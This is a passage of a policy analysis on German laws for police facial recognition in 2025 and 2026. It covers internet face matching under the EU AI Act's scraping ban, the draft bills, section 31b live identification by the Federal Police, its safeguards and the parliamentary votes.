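AlgorithmWatch commissioned Lewandowski of the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences to write a technical report on the question, published in 2025. The Bundestag's research services, which advise its members, reviewed the report in *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026) and asked three other experts for their views. All of them agreed that a workable search needs a database.

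This is because of how a face search works. Software turns each face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. It can compare two photographs directly without storing anything else. But to find one face among billions of pictures, it needs templates for all of them and an index to avoid checking them one by one. Lewandowski counts any such searchable collection as a database, even a temporary one. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban also count temporary databases.

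Lewandowski considered several ways around this. A program could visit websites only after police had entered a photograph, and delete each picture after comparing it. Searching the whole internet this way would take months or years, by which time many pages would have changed, and website operators would probably block the program. Searching only certain sites helps little, because a single platform can hold billions of images. Few platforms offer official interfaces for automated access, and those that do restrict them heavily. Ordinary image search engines find pictures with similar captions or a similar look, so they are of little use for recognising a particular face.

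The research services added that Lewandowski had judged practicability by the standards of a normal web search, but detectives in a murder case may accept a slow and incomplete method. If they already know where a suspect lives or who the suspect's friends are, they may need to check far fewer pictures.

AlgorithmWatch argues that face matching requires a database and that the Act bans such databases without exception, so a German law that permits face matching contradicts EU law. The research services considered this argument too sweeping, because the ban applies only if the scraping is untargeted and an AI system is involved.

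The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible. If police built a new database for each case and limited it to a particular group of people, their scraping would be targeted. The research services doubted that this would be practical, since it would take time and defeat the purpose of searching widely. Some legal scholars also argue that scraping remains untargeted if the group is too large and vague, which would presumably rule out a group such as "men in Germany between 20 and 40".

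Programs that collect pictures from websites can follow fixed rules, so they do not necessarily count as AI under the Act. The research services therefore concluded that the ban probably applies if police use an AI-based method, but that the AI Act does not prohibit the practice if they use conventional software. Data protection law and the constitution might still prohibit it.

This argument is weaker than it looks. By the research services' own account, a collection of photographs becomes a facial recognition database only once software has extracted the biometric features. Modern systems do this with neural networks, which are clearly AI. Older methods without AI exist, but police would be unlikely to choose them for a search of the whole internet. A defender of the argument could reply that the Act bans AI systems that build databases "through" scraping, whereas the neural network only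 processes what an ordinary program has already scraped. That reading fits the wording but would leave very little of the ban. Only the European Court of Justice can settle the matter, and no EU court had ruled on it by January 2026.

The government also cannot avoid the question by calling the searches a matter of national security, because the Act's exemption for national security covers only systems that serve that purpose exclusively. National security can include counter-terrorism, but the June 2025 drafts that the Bundestag's research services examined also covered other crimes and asylum seekers, and allowed police to look for contacts, victims and witnesses.

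### The bills of 2026

In March 2026 the new coalition's interior and justice ministries circulated three draft laws. The interior ministry (Bundesinnenministerium), under Alexander Dobrindt of the CSU, wrote two of them. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) covers the general work of the BKA and the Federal Police. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren* (2026) covers international terrorism. The SPD-led justice ministry (Bundesjustizministerium) wrote the third, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), which covers criminal investigations.

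In 2024 the coalition put all the police powers for face matching into the bill that needed the Bundesrat's consent, and lost them all. In 2026 the powers are divided among three drafts, and only the one on terrorism requires consent, so the state governments can no longer block the other two simply by withholding it.

The government sent the first of these drafts to the Bundestag in May, as the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026). The powers it gives the BKA are wider than those of 2024 in almost every respect:

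| | SPD, Greens and FDP, 2024 | CDU/CSU and SPD, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To identify or locate a person | Also to investigate the facts and find links to other crimes |
| Crimes | At first the telephone-tapping list, then a narrower one | Any crime of considerable significance, in particular those on the telephone-tapping list |
| Court order | For every search (first draft) | Only if someone outside the EU runs the search |
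| Outside contractors | Only in the EU or Schengen-associated countries (amended text) | Also elsewhere, if national security requires it |
| Deletion | At once, unless the data provide a lead in the same case (first draft) | At once, unless they provide a lead in the same case or another one |

The interior ministry's March draft still had the stricter deletion rule. The lack of a court order requirement is also in tension with Article 26(10) of the AI Act, which requires approval, regardless of German law, when the BKA uses AI to locate a suspect it has already identified.

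The government justifies the bill by arguing that police need modern tools, including AI, to respond to the Islamic State, violent left-wing extremists who attack the power supply, lone attackers and organised crime. BDK (2026), the association of criminal police officers, considers internet face matching highly important for identifying people and solving complex cases. WisteV (2026), an association for economic criminal law, called the aim of the justice ministry's draft legitimate but its safeguards insufficient, and warned that searches could capture intimate material. The ministry's draft later reached the Bundestag as the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung*.

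On 21 September 2026 the Bundestag's interior committee heard eight experts. Köver (2026) reported in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that almost all of them except the police representatives wanted changes, and some wanted the committee to drop the plans. Markus Löffelmann, a professor at the federal university for public administration, rejected the government's view that the Constitutional Court's rulings on video surveillance and number-plate scanners could simply be applied to face searches. Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch argued that the duty to delete data would achieve little, because people would have to assume that their faces were in the database anyway. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP defended the bill, arguing that it clearly distinguishes public data from private communication and allows searches only for a specific reason.

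In her testimony, Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, welcomed the option for police to use outside providers such as PimEyes, a commercial face-search engine, because the police would then not have to collect and store the pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids. However, the bill expressly allows the BKA to collect such data from the internet itself. It permits outside help only if the BKA's own search would be technically impossible or disproportionately laborious, and a legal ban does not make a search technically impossible.

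Köver objected that providers like PimEyes also break the AI Act, so the BKA would be paying someone else to do what it may not do itself. The BKA could argue that the Act bans the use of systems that build such databases, not searches of an existing one. But PimEyes has to keep collecting new pictures for its searches to stay useful, and a police force that relies on it helps sustain that collection. European data protection authorities already consider the practice unlawful, independently of the AI Act.

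The Bundestag does not appear to have voted on the three bills by early December 2026.

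## Live facial recognition becomes federal law, 2025 and 2026

The May 2025 coalition agreement between CDU/CSU and SPD, *Verantwortung für Deutschland*, included internet face matching but not live facial recognition. The parties agreed to let police identify serious offenders retrospectively ("retrograde biometrische Fernidentifizierung") under narrow conditions, and to use video surveillance at crime hotspots so that police could identify suspects afterwards. The government's bill for a new Federal Police Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2025), was mainly about telecommunications and had no clause on live identification. The coalition's parliamentary groups added one seven months later.

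Police in the state of Hesse, where the CDU and SPD also govern together, had already begun using live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station in summer 2025. Hesse's police law allows it for much the same purposes as the later federal law, including searches for missing people and abduction victims.

### The Left's motion for a ban

In March 2026 the Bundestag debated a new motion from the Left (paper 21/4759) for a national ban on remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition in public spaces. The motion asked the government to use the opening clauses of the AI Act for such a bill. In the digital committee on 10 June, CDU/CSU and SPD voted against the motion, the Greens and the Left supported it, and AfD abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026).

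The Greens wanted to rule out both live and retrospective identification, a stricter position than that of the government they had belonged to in 2022. They argued that such identification deters people from taking part in public life, could discriminate and is of doubtful benefit to the police. The Left argued that the software makes noticeably more mistakes with Black people. The AfD objected that a ban would block useful security tools and said it would vote against the motion, but then abstained.

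The SPD's reason is the hardest to follow. It argued that the bill implementing the AI Act, which the Bundestag also decided on in June, already fulfilled the motion's central intentions. But that bill mainly settles which German authorities supervise AI. The motion's central intention was a ban, which the Greens wanted in the implementing law because the bill did not contain one.

The SPD added that developments in Europe had made the motion obsolete. In 2026, an amendment known as the digital omnibus did extend the EU's list of prohibited practices to AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent or depictions of child abuse, but these new prohibitions do not cover cameras in stations. CDU/CSU thanked the government for its work on the amendment and gave the committee no other reason for voting against the motion.

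### Whom the Federal Police may search for

Four weeks later the two coalition groups proposed section 31b of the Federal Police Act. Its title is "Biometrische Detektion in Echtzeit" (real-time biometric detection), but the official reasons, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, acknowledge that this is the real-time remote identification that Article 5 of the AI Act restricts. The Federal Police may search for four groups of people:

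- those responsible for an urgent danger to someone's life, or to the existence or security of the Federation or a state;
- those who, on the basis of specific facts, are likely to commit a terrorist crime within a foreseeable time;
- particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- particular missing persons, if there are sufficient signs that their life is in urgent danger or their health at risk of serious harm.

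Germany left out one of the EU's three exceptions, the one for suspects of 16 kinds of serious crime. The Federal Police therefore may not scan a station for a murderer merely because he is on the run. They may scan for him if he is about to kill again, which they could probably argue if he is armed. How much the omission limits the police will depend on how strictly the courts interpret "urgent danger".

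| | Article 5 of the AI Act | Section 31b |
|---|---|---|
| Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Missing persons | Allowed | Only if in serious danger |
| Threat to people | Life or physical safety | Life only |
| Terrorism | Genuine threat of an attack | People likely to commit a terrorist crime |
| Danger to the existence or security of the state | Not listed | Allowed |
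| Suspects of listed crimes | Allowed | Not used |
| Urgent cases | Police must apply for authorisation within 24 hours | Order lapses unless a court confirms it within 24 hours |
| Length of a search | What is strictly necessary | The same, and at most 72 hours per order, renewable |
| Notice to the authorities | Every use | Every application and its outcome, within three months |

In most rows the German law is at least as strict as the Act. It is less strict on dangers to the existence or security of the state. According to the official reasons for the law, this ground falls under the Act's exceptions, but the only dangers those exceptions cover are threats to life or physical safety and terrorist attacks. Someone planning to sabotage a government data centre at night might threaten the security of the state without endangering anybody or planning a terrorist attack. A court could resolve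 the conflict by reading the German clause narrowly, since EU law takes precedence.

### How a search works

Only the heads of the Federal Police headquarters or of a regional directorate, their deputies, and the heads of department at headquarters may apply for a search. They apply to the local court where their authority is based. The application must name the person as far as possible and specify the photographs or other data, their source, the place and duration of the search, and the software's maker and product name. The court decides without hearing the person. In an urgent case the same officials may order the search themselves.

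The court may extend an order by up to 72 hours at a time for as long as the conditions persist. Police must therefore return to a judge at least every three days to continue a search, but the law does not cap the number of extensions or stations. The time and place must stay within what is strictly necessary.

Police then put the person into a separate file, which may hold only photographs, biometric templates, an anonymised reason for the search and warnings for officers, such as that the person is armed or suicidal. Police may not link the file to any other database. The software can report that someone in the file is at a certain station, but not who it is. It may use only live images, not recordings.

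Two officers trained in the risks of AI must check each match separately before anyone acts on it. The AI Act would have let Germany drop the second check entirely. Section 31b lets one officer check alone only if waiting would be dangerous, but searches for abducted children and terrorists are often urgent, so the exception could become common. If the match is wrong, police must not keep the data.

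The rules on suppliers are much stricter than those in the bill on internet face matching. The Federal Police must run the comparison themselves and may not pass data to third parties or send it abroad. The software must come from a supplier in the EU or a Schengen-associated country. This requirement seems to apply to the company that provides the system, not the one that developed the algorithm, so a European firm could perhaps sell software that uses a foreign algorithm.

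Police must afterwards inform the person they searched for, but not the people whose faces they scanned. Police must also log the number of false alarms and report to the interior ministry on their use of the power, and the Bundestag publishes the report. The federal data protection commissioner and a new market surveillance chamber for AI receive notice of every application. An evaluation with a scientific institution begins two years after the first system starts operating, but the law sets no deadline for the results. The evaluation must cover both effectiveness and the effects on fundamental rights. This is a clear improvement on the Südkreuz test, for which the ministry had not defined success in advance.

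### The search for an abducted child

The coalition's standard example was an abducted child. Suppose a nine-year-old disappears and a witness has seen her with a man near a large station. She belongs to the third group, so police do not need to show that her life is in danger. The head of the regional directorate orders the search at once because a train could leave within minutes, and a colleague applies to the court.

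Police turn a recent photograph into a template, and the software compares it with every face that the station's cameras pick up from then on. If the person in the photograph passed through half an hour earlier, the software cannot find her, because it has no access to recordings. Officers would have to watch the recordings themselves or rely on another legal power.

An alarm shows the officers two pictures and a note such as "abducted child, companion possibly armed". They compare the faces and send a patrol to the platform. Once they find her, they must end the search and delete her data from the file. They must also end the search if the court refuses to confirm the order or does not confirm it in time.

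It is less clear whether police may also search for the man. If he threatens the child's life, he falls into the first group. If he is a father who has taken his daughter in a custody dispute, he is probably just a suspect, and Germany did not adopt the exception for suspects. Police could then use the software to search for the girl but not for him.

Such a search would probably produce few false alarms. In the second phase at Südkreuz, the more lenient setting wrongly matched 0.34 percent of passers-by with a database of around 300 faces. If every face contributed equally to these errors, a search for one face would wrongly match about 0.001 percent of passers-by, or roughly one person a day at a station with 106,000 daily travellers. Face recognition tends to make more mistakes with children, so the true number might be higher, but officers could easily check a handful of alarms a day.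 Much of the practical criticism of the Südkreuz test therefore does not apply to a search with so few targets, though more of it would apply if courts approved searches for hundreds of people at once.

### Detecting behaviour without identifying anyone

Section 31a, which the coalition added at the same time, concerns behaviour rather than identity. It lets software search live video for movements and locations that suggest a crime, for weapons and other dangerous objects, and for people in danger. Examples in the official reasons include punches, sudden falls, graffiti on trains, people in railway tunnels, "train surfers" on carriage roofs, and people who stay unusually long at places where suicides are likely.

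Under section 31a, police need no court order and face no time limit, so it will probably affect travellers far more often than section 31b. An officer must check each alarm. If there is a real danger, the software may mark the person and track them from camera to camera.

The law forbids software from detecting patterns ("zur Erkennung von Mustern") with biometric data that could identify particular people. Read literally, the ban covers detection but not any tracking that follows. The coalition presumably meant to cover both, since CDU/CSU stressed that police would identify nobody. But tracking software has to recognise a marked person on the next camera, and the coalition could easily have written a rule allowing it to use clothing but not the face, and did not.

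The official reasons refer to a partly comparable clause in Hesse's police law.

### The vote that had to be repeated

The interior committee had heard six experts on the Federal Police bill in January 2026, when the bill did not yet contain either section. According to the Left, the coalition submitted its amendments on the evening before the committee's final meeting on 8 July. The committee therefore never held a hearing on live facial recognition, and the Greens and the Left complained about this. CDU/CSU and SPD approved the bill, the Greens and the Left voted against it, and AfD abstained.

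The bill needed the votes of a majority of all members of the Bundestag, not just of those present. When the Bundestag voted on 10 July, it approved the bill in second reading but did not make the required finding about this majority in the third, according to its official minutes (2026). Almost everybody nevertheless believed that the law had passed, and both the dpa report in taz, *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026), and the SPD group announced that it had.

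The Bundestag repeated the final vote on 25 September without a debate (Hausding, 2026, *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*). This time CDU/CSU and SPD had asked for a roll call. The result was 322 votes in favour, 134 against and 118 abstentions. The yes votes exceeded the 316 the coalition needed by six (abgeordnetenwatch, *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*). Three AfD members joined the Greens and the Left in voting no. Since only yes votes counted towards the 316, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

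The Bundesrat gave its consent the same day, according to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The mistake in July had not delayed the law, because the Bundesrat had no sitting planned in high summer. Its consent completed the parliamentary process, but the law still needed the federal president's signature and publication.

### The groups' reasons

CDU/CSU described live recognition as a tool for narrowly defined situations with high legal hurdles, and stressed that police would store biometric data only after a match. It also hoped the law would set a direction for state police laws. In *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026), the interior minister was less restrained, calling stations and airports "Freiheitsachsen" (axes of freedom) and telling the Greens that they were not on the side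 of security.

The SPD listed safeguards for the committee: a judge's approval, limits on time and place, and no storage of biometric data without cause. Sebastian Fiedler, its home affairs spokesman, said in the SPD-Fraktion's *Das Bundespolizeigesetz bekommt einen lange überfälligen Modernisierungsschub* (2026) that members of parliament had agreed to allow AI "where it can save lives", and called the result balanced. Three and a half years earlier, "no biometric recognition in public spaces" had been one of the group's red lines for the AI Act. The SPD did not mention that red line or the promise of 2021 in the press release or the committee statement, nor did it explain there why it had changed its mind. The party could have argued that a search for an abducted child is not the surveillance it had meant to prevent.

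AfD's abstention had little to do with facial recognition. The group complained in general terms that the bill relied too much on technology and surveillance and did too little about borders, deportations and people smuggling. It also objected to a new check on Federal Police applicants, which involves the domestic intelligence service and which AfD feared would become a test of political opinions. The SPD defended the check as protection against infiltration by extremists. AfD wrote in its committee statement that it rejected the bill, but then abstained, as it had on the Left's motion.

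The Greens agreed that the 1994 law needed replacing. In their motion of 7 July, *Rechtsstaat stärken, Grundrechte schützen* (von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues, 2026), they accepted that the police need modern technology but had serious constitutional doubts about the two new sections. They also saw a tension with the AI Act and expected people to behave differently if they lost their anonymity in public. The Greens also voted for the coalition's separate resolution on safer stations. The Left rejected the bill as an authoritarian expansion of police powers and wanted to make stations safer through social policy, such as measures against homelessness.

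### Objections and replies

In the sharpest exchange, Dobrindt attacked the Green member Irene Mihalic for claiming that live recognition does not make anyone safer. He said "biometric detection in real time" would help police spot armed fights near the tracks, find people in danger and identify terrorists. The fights are a bad example, because software detects them under section 31a without recognising anybody. The other two examples are fair, but he offered no evidence of how often they occur or how often police had failed for lack of the technology. According to an estimate in the committee's report, the Federal Police take about 80 preventive measures of all kinds a year that require a court. If live searches are equally rare, both their benefit and their harm may be smaller than the debate suggested.

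The coalition responded to the complaint about lost anonymity by saying that the system keeps nothing about people who do not match. This safeguard is important but does not fully answer the objection. The Federal Constitutional Court decided in 2018 that an automatic check of number plates interferes with the rights of every driver it covers, even if police delete the data immediately. The same reasoning should apply to faces, which people cannot leave at home as they can a car. A court would then have to decide whether the purpose justifies the interference. It probably does when police are looking for a kidnapped child at one station for a few hours. The justification is weaker when they are looking for somebody who might commit a crime "within a foreseeable time", particularly if they renew the order repeatedly.

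Passers-by would also find it hard to challenge a particular search in court, since nobody tells them about it, but they could try to challenge the law itself.

The objection that a narrow power will grow is harder to judge because it concerns future laws. The coalition can fairly point out that it declined an exception the EU had offered. But a later majority could extend the law to suspects by adding a single sentence, and CDU/CSU itself presented the law as a model for others.

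### A similar power for the Federal Criminal Police

Some state governments wanted broader powers even before section 31b existed. On 29 May 2026 the Bundesrat's interior committee recommended that the chamber ask for live identification by the BKA as well (Bundesrat, *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse*, 2026). The recommendation was for the 12 June sitting, at which the Bundesrat was to comment on the bill against international terrorism. The states have some leverage because the bill needs the Bundesrat's consent.

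The committee argued that officers cannot compare every face in a dense crowd with a wanted list, while software can do so without tiring. It wanted to use only the EU exception for threats to life and terrorist attacks, and insisted that the aim was to search for particular people, not to observe the population. Its reasoning resembles the coalition's case for section 31b, but the searches would cover a larger area. Travellers can recognise the places where the Federal Police work, whereas the BKA could search for a terrorist suspect in any square or shopping street with suitable cameras.
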